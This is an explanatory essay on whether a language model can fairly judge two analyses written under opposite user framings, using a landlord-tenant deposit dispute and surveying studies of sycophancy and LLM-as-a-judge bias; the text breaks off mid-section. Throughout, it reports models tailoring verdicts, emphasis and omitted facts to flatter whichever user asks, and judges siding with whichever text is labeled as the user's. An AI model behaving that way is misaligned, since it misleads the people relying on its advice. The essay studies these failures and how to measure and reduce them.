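# Can a language model reliably judge answers that were shaped by opposite user framings?

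## Two opposed answers and a model asked to decide

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The text a user sends is called the prompt. People who describe a problem in a prompt usually also show what they believe, want or stand to gain, and this part of the prompt is called the framing. Models tend to adjust their answers to fit the framing, which researchers call sycophancy.

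Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree over an $1,800 deposit. The tenant moved out after three years and left scuffed walls and a broken door. The landlord tells a chatbot that he has had to repaint the whole flat, and asks whether he can keep the deposit. It gives him an orderly analysis based on the tenant's duty to return the flat in good condition, and concludes that he can keep all of it. The tenant tells the same chatbot that her landlord is holding on to her savings over some marks on a wall. It answers that tenants generally do not pay for ordinary wear, and concludes that he owes her the full sum. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, documents the same pattern and calls the result "professionally packaged error". Models adopt the client's interests and understanding of the law as a premise, then use their legal knowledge to support it.

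A common remedy is for one of the two to paste both analyses into a third chat, leave out who is asking, and request a decision. The analyses form a framed pair, meaning two answers to the same question under opposite framings, and the model in the third chat acts as a judge. (This is not yet a debate, in which two models argue opposite answers before a judge, because neither analysis replies to the other.) The judge has no user's side to favor, but it still may not work out for itself what the landlord can deduct. It may only reconcile the two texts, which means building a verdict from what they say without checking which of their claims are true. Both kinds of verdict come with reasons and can look the same to a reader.

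Researchers have used language models as judges since about 2023, mostly to grade the output of other models. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish judges that take one item at a time from those that take a pair or a list. In single-answer judging, the model would read the landlord's analysis alone and score it, then do the same with the tenant's. In pairwise judging, it would read both together and name the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines pairwise judging as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the two. A typical prompt, printed in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), allows the verdicts "A", "B" and a tie, but has no verdict for two wrong answers.

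Comparing answers in pairs still has advantages over scoring them individually. Single scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave two responses to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. Pairwise comparison almost always produced a winner. It also worked better for human experts in a benchmark described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers. Practising attorneys graded answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise judgments recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their scores against a list of criteria barely did.

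But the better of two answers can still be wrong. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, chose single-answer judging for their experiments partly for this reason. They argue that pairwise judging is something like a multiple-choice problem, which may obscure how well the model can really judge. A consistent judge can also be wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues separate reliability, whether a measurement gives stable results, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. A judge that sided with the landlord in every dispute would be perfectly reliable, but it would be wrong whenever the tenant was right.

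### Three tasks behind one request

The instruction "Look at both and tell us the answer" can mean any of three tasks, and a judge's success at one is poor evidence that it will succeed at another.

A model can decide which answer is correct only if the question has a correct answer. If the question is whether the landlord can charge for repainting, and the law treats three years of scuffs as ordinary wear, then the tenant's analysis is right on that point and the landlord's is wrong. Anyone who knows the law can check the model's verdict.

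A judge that merges the two answers instead of choosing one might propose splitting the deposit, $900 each, which sounds fair but may have no basis in the lease. Merging can also discard a correct answer. The procedure in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) ends with a model that must choose an existing attempt by its number, because a model that was free to synthesize tended to solve the problem again and produce a new answer, often a wrong one. However, a judge that can only choose cannot be right when every attempt is wrong.

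A grader checking whether both users were treated equally is judging the chatbot, not the deposit dispute. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots 1,000 personal conflicts, each told once from either side, and asked for only a verdict on whether the writer was at fault. In the consumer apps, the share of conflicts in which a chatbot cleared both parties ranged from about 21% for Gemini 3 Flash to 45% for ChatGPT-5.3. Counting these cases doesn't require knowing who was really at fault. For the same reason, the count misses errors that are consistent across both tellings, so a chatbot that blamed the wrong person whichever side was writing would score zero for this kind of sycophancy.

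### What counts as independent judgment

Only the task of deciding has a right answer to measure against, and a judge's accuracy on that task means little unless it is compared with the accuracy achieved on the same pairs without the judge. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) makes this comparison by giving every selection rule, whether a model judge, a majority vote or picking the first candidate, the same fixed set of answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule.

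Three baselines matter for framed pairs. The first is a coin toss, which is right half the time when exactly one text is correct. The second is the neutral answer, which the judge model gives to the same question with no framing and without seeing the pair. In the deposit case, someone would state the facts and ask without taking a side. The third is a surface rule, such as "take the longer text", which uses only features like length, order or the number of headings. Order and length do influence model judges (position bias and verbosity bias), so a judge could in principle just be applying a surface rule and adding a fluent explanation. A judge shows independent judgment to the extent that it beats all three baselines on the same pairs.

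Doing better than chance was once difficult for a model judging pairs of answers. *JuICE* (2026) notes that on an earlier benchmark, JudgeBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o did only slightly better than random on pairs that required objective reasoning. But beating chance shows much less when the model already knows the subject. Such a model can score well above chance by picking the text whose conclusion matches the answer it would have given anyway, without weighing the arguments in either text.

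Chance is also not always 50%. In *GRACE*, Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) had up to four copies of a model answer data-analysis questions by writing and running code, then had the same model judge the results. When at least one result was correct, the judge chose a correct one in 86.3% of decisions. Most candidates were correct to begin with, so a random pick would have succeeded in about 81% of the same cases. Over all 263 decisions, the judge was right in 66.9%, about four percentage points more than a majority vote (63.1%) or a random pick (62.9%).

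### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a researcher collects 200 framed pairs on questions with known answers. In 160 pairs, one text is correct and the other is wrong. In the other 40, both are wrong. The judge model's neutral answer is right for 115 of the 160. When the model then judges the pairs, it picks the correct text in 100 of the 115 cases where its neutral answer was right and in 12 of the 45 where it was not.

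| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer right | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| Neutral answer wrong | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 112 | 48 | 160 |

The judge is right in 112 of 160 pairs, or 70%. Random guessing would get about 80 right, and its chance of getting 112 or more is below one in a million. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the judge works well.

But the neutral answer was right 115 times. Net gain is the number of cases only the judge got right minus the number only the neutral answer got right, which here is 12 − 15 = −3. The landlord and the tenant would have done at least as well by asking once, in neutral terms, instead of producing the two analyses.

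A net loss of three cases is too small to show that the judge does harm. The usual check is an exact McNemar test, which *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) uses to compare ways of selecting an answer. The test counts only the cases on which two methods disagree, here 27. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 15 would occur about 70% of the time, so the judge appears to have made no measurable difference.

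The 12 and the 15 are still worth reporting along with their difference. A judge with no gains and three losses would also have a net gain of −3, but it would be repeating its neutral answer almost every time. In the example, reading the pair changed the outcome in 27 cases, with no net benefit.

The most damaging result in the table is for the 45 questions that the model got wrong by itself, where a second look was supposed to help. The judge picked the correct text on 12 of them, while random guessing would have picked it on about 22 or 23. The judge presumably did worse than chance because the wrong text agreed with the model's own mistake.

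The example doesn't compare the judge with a surface rule, such as always picking the longer text, and a real study would need to. If the longer text were correct in 110 of the 160 pairs, that rule would score within two pairs of the judge.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) use a measure similar to net gain, which they call the correction rate. Their judge model first answers a question, then compares its own answer with a conflicting one from another model. The correction rate is the share of wrong initial answers that the judge gives up minus the share of right ones that it gives up. In the invented example, with the neutral answer as the initial one, the correction rate is 12/45 minus 15/115, or about +14 percentage points, even though the judge's net gain is negative. The signs differ because the correction rate gives both groups equal weight, while the neutral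 answer in the example is right far more often than it is wrong. For most of their models, Kim and Khashabi split the pairs evenly between the two groups, so the discrepancy hardly arises in their data, but it would arise in everyday use of a model that is usually right.

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, compared models' accuracy as judges with their accuracy when answering directly. They sampled 12 answers to each multiple-choice question and showed the judge the distinct ones with their reasoning. In one group of cases, the correct answer had appeared but trailed by too many votes for four more samples to close the gap. In these cases, small models were right 34% of the time when judging their own candidates and 15% when answering directly. On the same cases, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 70% when answering directly to 76% when judging, and the confidence interval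 for that gain barely excludes zero.

That group favours the judge because the vote was already wrong, so the judge could do little harm. A judge can help less and do more harm when the answer available without it is better. Where the correct answer was leading, the small judges dropped it in 29% of cases. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) also found that letting a judge select the answer lowered accuracy by 3.22 percentage points compared with a vote when correct candidates were already in the majority.

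### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

Of the 40 invented pairs with no correct answer, the judge flags 4 and endorses a wrong answer in the other 36. If a correct flag counts as a right verdict, the judge is right on 116 of the 200 pairs, or 58%, compared with 70% on the 160 pairs alone. A study can easily miss this failure. Kim and Khashabi, for instance, built every pair so that exactly one answer was right, which suits their question but doesn't test how a judge handles two wrong answers.

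The deposit dispute could well be such a case. Suppose the law lets the landlord deduct $300 for the door and nothing for the paint. His analysis awards him $1,800, and the tenant's awards him nothing. Neither answer gives the correct $300, and neither does their midpoint, $900. A judge has to use the lease, the law or its own calculation to reach the right figure, or even to see that both answers are wrong. Choosing by coin flip or word count scores zero on these pairs, and a judge that only reconciles the two answers can succeed only by accident. These pairs are therefore a much better test than pairs in which one answer is correct.

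The test needs a control, because a judge that rejected everything would pass it. *GRACE* provides a real case with such a control. Its judge was explicitly allowed to reject all the candidates, and it did so in 6 of the 59 decisions (10.2%) where all of them were wrong. It also rejected 11 of the 204 sets that contained a correct answer, so 11 of its 17 rejections were mistakes.

Allowing a judge to reject every candidate answer is evidently not enough when all of them are wrong. Li and Li told their judges that every candidate might be wrong and let them choose options that no candidate had proposed. When the correct answer was missing from the candidates, neither the small judges nor the large one did measurably better than the same model answering directly. This may be partly because models tend to approve answers in general. Lin and colleagues had eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier,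 mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and every one approved too many. On average, the share that a model called correct exceeded the true share by between 11 and 22 percentage points.

### Pairs with a planted error

A researcher can also test the judge by planting an error. The researcher copies a correct analysis and changes a single step on which the conclusion depends. In the deposit case, the copy might misstate the deadline by which the landlord had to list his deductions, and conclude that he has lost the right to make any. The two texts match in length, tone and layout, and differ only in the error and what follows from it, so a judge that relies on surface features will do no better than chance.

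The planted error has to be serious enough that missing it is a significant failure. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a separate model to check that each planted error could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) bases its method on mutation testing, in which software engineers deliberately put faults into a program to see whether their tests detect them. Six judges evaluate correct and faulty records of an AI agent's work in a patient's file. The study also includes records with harmless edits to identify any judge that marks every change as an error.

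Even then, a judge can pick the right answer by luck, so *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) grades the stated reason as well as the choice. The reason counts only if it names the planted error. Saying that one answer is "more accurate" doesn't count, and neither does criticizing some other flaw. In the deposit example, the judge would have to point to the deadline.

Planted errors are too clean to represent real ones well. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same judge scored 0.939 on errors constructed in clinical notes for the study and 0.827 on errors curated by physicians. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) also warns that an answer that avoids the planted false claim may contain other mistakes, so a judge that flags it has not necessarily raised a false alarm. A pass on planted errors is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. The landlord's real analysis might combine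 a wrong deadline, a generous reading of the lease and silence about the age of the paint. A judge that misses one isolated error in an otherwise sound text is unlikely to sort those out.

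## How a user's framing changes the answer

The errors in a real pair of framed answers start with the users' prompts, which the judge usually doesn't see. In the deposit case, the third chat doesn't include the landlord's complaint about repainting or the tenant's remark about her savings. The judge sees the finished answers, where any effects of those messages are mixed in with the law and the facts.

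Part of the difference between the two texts is legitimate. The landlord mentioned that he had repainted the whole flat and the tenant didn't, and a good answer should reflect the facts the user gives. Only the difference that would remain if both had given the same facts counts as sycophancy, so researchers try to hold the facts fixed and vary just the framing.

### Measuring the shift

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) define sycophancy counterfactually, as a model answering the same content differently than it would have if the user had taken the opposite view. They start with a prompt, such as a Reddit post asking whether the writer behaved badly in a personal conflict, and add one sentence that leans toward or away from a chosen verdict. For the deposit, that sentence could be "I'm certain he can keep it" or "I'm certain he can't keep it", neither of which adds any evidence.

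Their score, S, compares how often the model gives the chosen verdict in the two conditions:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(verdict | nudged toward it) + τ) / (P(verdict | nudged away from it) + τ) ]

P is the share of prompts on which the model gives the verdict, and τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved against the user.

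Suppose a researcher tries this on 100 deposit disputes, and the model lets the landlord keep the money in 60 of them when nudged toward that verdict and in 20 when nudged away. S is then log₁₀(0.60/0.20), or about 0.48. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 on the Reddit conflicts, a ratio of about 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least responsive of the six models there, averaging 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3.

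The score depends on which verdict the researcher counts. In the same 100 disputes, the model tells the landlord to return the money in 80 cases when nudged toward that verdict and in 40 when nudged away, so S falls to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, although no answer has changed. Very high scores are also a poor measure of how much the framing changes the answers. Mistral reached 5.97 on one wording, but with 500 prompts, any score above about 2.7 means that the model never chose the verdict when nudged away from it, and τ then determines the size of the score.

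That 5.97 came from a task much like the judge's, in which the models read two answers to a question and named the better one. The nudge was "Consider that it's certainly A." All six models had higher average scores on this task than on the Reddit conflicts. The models had to reply with a single word, so they had no room to reason first, but the result still suggests a risk in pasting two analyses into a third chat and mentioning which one sounds right.

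### Which parts of a prompt matter

In *Ask Don't Tell*, a factorial experiment from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) separated several features of a framing that usually occur together. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters in health, relationships and hobbies, and turned each into ten statements: a plain claim, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), the last two also in the third person ("The user believes that..."), each in affirmative and negative form. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the answers for features such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement.

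Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Among statements, scores rose with certainty, mostly between plain claims and beliefs. The statistical model's estimates were −0.14 for plain claims, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. First-person versions scored somewhat higher than third-person ones (0.88 against 0.66). GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least.

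The gap between questions and statements may partly come from how the answers were graded. A bare question contains no opinion, so an answer to it can hardly be graded as too agreeable. The topics also had no single correct answer, so the experiment measures deference rather than error.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) fill that gap in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on about 42,000 factual questions, each with one short, checkable answer, and added a right or wrong opinion in 21 different wordings. The user's confidence mattered here too, but claimed expertise made little difference. The most damaging wording presented a wrong opinion as shared ("We think the answer is...") and cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. That wording also asked what "we" think, so some models may have been reporting the group's stated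 view instead of their own answer.

### From a shifted verdict to a slanted text

These experiments try to sway a model with a sentence or two, but the landlord and the tenant each tell a whole story, which gives the model much more to agree with. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 Reddit posts in which other users had cleared the writer of blame, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's side. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each telling. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-5 at 22%.

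All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but Klem and Peters found the same pattern in more recent consumer apps. GPT-4o's retellings may describe the wrongdoer's conduct more mildly than the original posts did, so some of the double acquittals could be responses to changed facts.

Cheng and colleagues also let the models answer at length and checked whether each answer accepted the writer's framing without questioning it. The models accepted both parties' framings in 76% of the conflicts. GPT-5 did so in 81%, even though it had cleared both parties in only 22%. A model can thus give fairly consistent verdicts and still base each answer on its user's assumptions. This matters more for a judge than the verdicts do, because the judge has to assess the full answers.

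*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) examines what such a text looks like when the model has every relevant fact. In each of its 160 scenarios, the model receives six facts, three in favor of a decision and three against, and must write a short summary to help someone decide. In one version, the system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model) calls for a summary based only on the facts. In the other, it gives the model a role and an employer's goal, such as raising enrollment in a health insurance plan.

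The 12 model configurations included nearly all the unfavorable facts, 99.6% in the neutral version and 98.5% in the version with a goal. But the goal changed the order and wording of the facts. When each favorable fact was paired with each unfavorable one, the favorable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often under the goal, and all 12 configurations used more favorable language. In one pair of summaries, the most a family could have to pay in a year went from "$8,900" to "just $8,900", and the plan's refusal to cover most care outside its network became an "emergency safety net".

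Human readers noticed the difference, at least in the worst cases. Two annotators read 50 pairs of summaries alongside the full list of facts, without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving too favorable an impression in 56% of their judgments on the 25 pairs scored as most distorted, and in 14% on the 25 least distorted pairs.

The goal in *JANUS* belongs to an institution rather than the user, so the study is only indirect evidence of how a user's wishes affect answers. Distortion was near zero for most models in the legal scenarios, which is mildly reassuring for the deposit case, although *DLawBench* points the other way. The task is probably also part of the reason for the low rate of omission, since it is easy to cover all the facts when summarizing a numbered list of six. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy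 in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead asked 13 models for a 200-word opinion on a short news item. A panel of model judges found that 9% of the answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the user expressed no view, and 28% did when the user argued for one side. Open-ended tasks, such as the landlord's request for advice, seem to leave more room for omission.

### What a reader could detect

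A judge can correct a distortion only if it can detect the distortion. Some changes caused by a user's framing take more information from outside the answer to detect than others.

| Change in the answer | Deposit example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded word | "Mere scuffs" or "serious damage" | The text alone |
| Slanted order or emphasis | Three paragraphs on the tenant's duties, one line on ordinary wear | The text alone, more easily beside the other one |
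| False statement | A wrong deadline for listing deductions | The text and the law |
| Misplaced confidence | "Clearly entitled" on a point that courts decide either way | The text and knowledge of how settled the point is |
| Fact missing from one text | The tenant's analysis never mentions the door | The other text |
| Fact missing from both texts | Neither analysis identifies the state whose law applies | Something outside the pair |

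Loaded words are the easiest sign of framing to spot, but a judge can spot one without knowing what it hides. The model that scored wording for *JANUS* agreed with a human check in 79 of 100 cases, but it could compare each sentence with the original fact and the employer's goal. A judge in a third chat has only the sentence.

A judge can check false and overconfident statements because they appear in the text, but it has to know the law, and it may share the mistake if the same model wrote the text. Confidence is a particularly poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Seo and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to their own answers. A user's opinion raised it most on the hardest questions, where a wrong opinion raised it almost as much as a right one. They didn't test whether this also leads to firmer language in long answers, but a judge shouldn't take a firm tone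 as evidence of knowledge.

Opposite framings do help with some omissions. The landlord has every reason to mention the broken door, so the judge learns about it even if the tenant's analysis ignores it. This is the best argument for giving a judge two framed answers instead of one, but it fails when neither user knows a fact or has an interest in it. If both people forgot to mention where the flat is, both analyses may rely on general principles about deposits without contradicting each other. A move-in inventory that neither of them has looked at since the first day would also be missing from both analyses. The judge can notice such gaps only by working out for itself what information a decision would require.

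### Why opposite framings do not cancel out

In the experiments, a framing that points toward the truth and one that points away from it often have effects of different sizes. Someone who gives both answers to a judge therefore has little experimental support for assuming that they lean about equally far from the truth, with the truth somewhere between them.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested one small, older model, Llama 3 8B, by presenting both sides of 25 topics and asking whether it agreed. On several matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. On well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the true statement most of the time and the false one less than 6% of the time.

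The same imbalance appears in the much larger experiment by Seo and colleagues. Averaged over topics, a user's wrong opinion overturned about 20% of the answers that the models had got right on their own, while a right opinion corrected about 53% of those they had got wrong. These figures also limit how often the two answers in a framed pair would disagree about who is right when one user holds the right opinion and the other a wrong one.

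On questions the model can answer correctly on its own, it switches to a wrong answer in about 20% of cases when the user states a wrong opinion, and in under 5% when the user states the right one. Both framed answers would therefore be correct at least 75% of the time. On questions the model can't answer on its own, it answers correctly in about 53% of cases when the user's opinion is right and in about 10% when it is wrong. Both answers would then be wrong at least 37% of the time, and the judge would have no correct answer to choose. These percentages are for short factual questions, and they would be different for something more complex, such as a dispute over a lease.

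Framing can also push a model away from the user's view. On contested yes/no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.97 when the user asked a leading question with high certainty ("Isn't it certainly the case?"), meaning it gave a verdict about a ninth as often when the user nudged toward it as when the user nudged away from it. In the study by Fu and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 moved left when users argued for the right, and vice versa.

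The two users' framings are also rarely equally strong. If the landlord writes "I'm convinced I can keep this" and the tenant asks "Do I have to pay for scuffs?", the results of Dubois and colleagues suggest that the model's answer to him will favor him more than its answer to her favors her. The midpoint of the two answers would then favor the landlord only because of how he phrased his message.

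### Asking neutrally in the first place

Either person could ask one neutral question instead of having a model judge two slanted analyses. For example, they could write, "A tenant moved out after three years, leaving scuffed walls and a broken door. How much of an $1,800 deposit can the landlord deduct?" This takes one request instead of three and doesn't frame the problem from either side. The answer also provides a baseline that a judge's verdict would have to improve on.

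Dubois and colleagues tested an automatic version of this remedy by having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering. Answers to unaltered statements scored 1.13 on the scale of their statistical model, where lower is less sycophantic. An instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" lowered the score to 0.51. Rewriting the statement as a question and answering it in the same reply lowered it to 0.16, and having one model rewrite the statement and pass only the question to another lowered it to −0.55. Using two models probably works better because the answering model never sees the original wording. In a public summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute advises users to ask whether something is true instead of stating that they believe it.

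Other simple fixes did worse. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, changing "I" to "the user" lowered sycophancy scores only slightly, and in *ELEPHANT*, retelling a conflict in the third person cut GPT-4o's rate of clearing both parties only from 40% to 35%. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model not to be sycophantic made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made two Claude models disagree with the user too readily. A longer prompt, which had the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, brought most models' scores close to zero, although Claude Haiku 4.5 moved even further against the user. Their questions had no correct answers, so scores near zero show that the answers became steadier but not whether they improved.

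Asking a question neutrally doesn't give a model information it lacks. If the model has learned, wrongly, that tenants owe money for every scuff, it will probably give the same wrong answer however politely or neutrally someone asks. Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting a prompt makes answers more accurate.

Neutral wording is also harder to achieve than it looks. The question "Can I deduct the damage to my walls?" already describes the scuffs as damage and identifies the writer as the landlord. Leading questions caused the weakest shifts of any sentence type in *SWAY*, yet most of those shifts were still toward the user. A chatbot may also have information about the user's side before the question arrives, from a stored profile or earlier conversations. All 13 models in the study by Fu and colleagues shifted their political stance when given only a description of the user's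 political group and no opinion. These answers showed fewer visible signs of bias than answers to a stated opinion did, so a user would have been less likely to notice the shift. Starting a new chat with memory turned off removes that source of framing.

A neutral question still depends on who supplies the facts. The landlord knows what the repainting cost, and the tenant knows what the walls looked like when she moved in. If only one of them writes the question, it draws on one account, whereas two framed answers at least draw on both. To include both accounts in a neutral question, the two would have to write it together, listing the facts they agree on and the ones they dispute, and leaving out the arguments.

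## Judging two texts side by side compared with answering a user who objects

If the landlord and the tenant can't agree on a joint question, they can still ask a model in a third chat to compare their two slanted analyses, hoping that it has no user to please. Kim and Khashabi tested how much this helps by giving models the same counterargument either as a user's objection or side by side with the models' own answer.

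### The same counterargument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets: one each on common sense, logic and medicine, and two on general academic subjects. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the questions and gave their reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi then picked questions on which another model had disagreed with it, and used the other model's answer to challenge it.

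In the rebuttal setting, the challenger's full reasoning arrived as the user's next message, with a request to take it into account and choose again. In the judge setting, the same model saw the question and both answers in a fresh prompt, labeled only as the first and second response, and had to decide which was correct. Three percentages describe the outcome:

- F is the share of all pairs in which the model ends up with the challenger's answer.
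- F_c is the same share among pairs where the model's own first answer was correct.
- F_i is the same share among pairs where its own first answer was incorrect.

In these terms, the correction rate is F_i − F_c. The table gives averages over the eight models, including five other ways of phrasing the user's objection.

| How the model met the other answer | F | F_c | F_i | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
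| Side by side, as a judge | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Rebuttal with half the reasoning cut | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
| Rebuttal with the answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is..." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| One short remark on where the two arguments diverge | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% | 20.8 |
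| "The answer should be..." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

Models adopted the challenger's answer less often when judging the two answers side by side (43.6%) than when responding to a user's full rebuttal (56.1%). Llama 3.3 70B changed most, from 86.0% after a rebuttal to 56.5% as a judge. But GPT-4o mini adopted the challenger's answer more often as a judge (46.1%) than after a rebuttal (37.6%). The drops for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were small enough that they could be due to chance.

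As judges, the models kept more of their initial answers, both right and wrong, so they were only slightly more accurate than when they answered a user's full rebuttal. The models started out right in about half the pairs, and one of the two answers was always right, so final accuracy is roughly 50% plus half the correction rate, or about 61% after a full rebuttal and 62% for a judge. Nearly all of the average improvement came from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. The other six models had an average correction rate of 22.6% after a full rebuttal and 22.5% as judges.

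At these average rates, a judge changes 31% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones, so these changes would lower its accuracy if the first answer was right in more than 64% of pairs.

### Reasons and bare assertions

Longer reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when the reasoning was wrong. Rebuttals with full reasoning led models to abandon 45% of their correct answers, compared with 16% for rebuttals that gave only an answer. Length may explain part of this (verbosity bias), but the models also responded somewhat to quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments in 319 of the full-rebuttal pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original argument when the challenged model had accepted it, and 2.6 points lower when the model had held firm. The differences varied widely, and in many pairs the model sided with the lower-scoring argument.

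The most persuasive message was "The answer should be C", which gave no reasoning. After reading it, models switched in 84.5% of pairs and abandoned three quarters of their correct answers. In the answer-only rebuttal, the user also gave no reasoning but asked the model to weigh the answer against its earlier analysis. GPT-4o mini switched in 4% of pairs after that rebuttal and in 71% after the flat assertion. Perhaps models treat the assertion as a correction from someone who has the answer key, which would make sense in a quiz but not for the tenant, who has no answer key for the question about her deposit.

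### What the comparison leaves open

The two settings differed in the output they required as well as in who seemed to be speaking. Under the judge prompt, the model had to analyze both lines of reasoning before giving a verdict, while under the full-rebuttal prompt it had to answer with only a letter. Some of the judge's resistance may therefore come from writing the analysis first. Kim and Khashabi also don't report swapping the order of the two answers. If the model's own answer always came first, a preference for the first answer would look like resistance to the challenger.

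The study's pairs also differ from framed pairs. Its two answers came from different models solving the same question with no user to please, so the wrong ones were ordinary mistakes. In the deposit case, one model wrote both analyses, and each favors the person who asked for it. The study's questions were also multiple choice and had an answer key. Its results support judging a disagreement outside the conversation where it arose, but they can't show how well a model would judge the landlord's and the tenant's texts.

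### How the user's side gets back in

A third chat stays neutral only if the prompt doesn't identify who is asking. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes over things like shared yards, loans and inheritances, with a paragraph from each party. The model always received both paragraphs in full and had to answer "You" or "Them". Only the order of the paragraphs and their labels, "My side" and "Their side", changed.

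Labeling an account as the user's own raised the log-odds that each of the two models in the study would side with it. The average increase was 9.34 for GPT-4.1, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000, and 16.10 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. These increases don't translate directly into changed verdicts, because a model can become far less sure of an answer and still give it. The accounts were identical in both conditions, so the whole shift came from the labels.

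Telling the models to disregard the labels didn't eliminate the gap. Qwen's gap stayed above 11 under every instruction. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to imagine not knowing, reduced its gap but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the gap, to 5.94 against the user.

Some models lean against the user without any such instruction. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026), the user and a friend have bet on a factual question and the model names the winner, so, as with the deposit, one person's gain is the other's loss. Claude Sonnet 3.7 let the user win 3% of the bets that the user should have lost, and failed to name the user in 17% of those the user should have won. For Mistral Large, the figures were 6% and 15%. Two other models leaned toward the user: GPT-4o, at 21% and 15%, and a Gemini 2.5 model, at 18% and 6%.

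The bias against the user disappeared in Claude and Mistral when there was no bet and the user just asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" So a person who pastes in two texts and mentions which side is theirs can't correct for the bias afterwards, because its direction varies with the model and the situation. The smaller gaps are less certain than the number of trials suggests, because Ben Natan and Tsur repeated each prompt 50 times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the results are based mostly on 100 questions.

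In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They identified one editor as the user by replacing that editor's username with "Me", and left what everyone had written unchanged. With all usernames in place, four models picked the attacker's behavior as more problematic in 66.7% of judgments. This fell to 58.5% when the attacker was "Me". With the attack itself cut from the transcript, the same username change lowered the rate from 48.2% to 38.3%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B accounted for most of the drop, while GPT-4.1 mini's judgments moved by only about two points.

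The label mattered much less for a factual question. About 75% of the time, the models recognized that the conversation ended in an attack, whether or not the attacker was labeled "Me". This is a reason to ask the judge what the landlord may deduct rather than which party behaved worse.

Labeling an innocent editor as "Me" seemed to improve the judgments, but mostly because a model that avoids blaming "Me" can find the attacker by elimination when only two people are talking. When the model saw the full transcript and was asked who had made the attack, the gain was 13 percentage points with two speakers, and there was no gain with six. Most disputes that people bring to a chatbot have two parties, so a test in which the user is always innocent would overstate how well a biased model judges them.

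### Asking about a person instead of a claim

A judge's answer can also shift when the user isn't part of the conversation being judged. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) compared two ways of having a model check answers to 790 factual questions. In the first, the model read a statement and decided whether it was correct. In the second, the Conversational Judgment Task, the model read a dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 gave the same answer, then decided whether Speaker 2 was correct.

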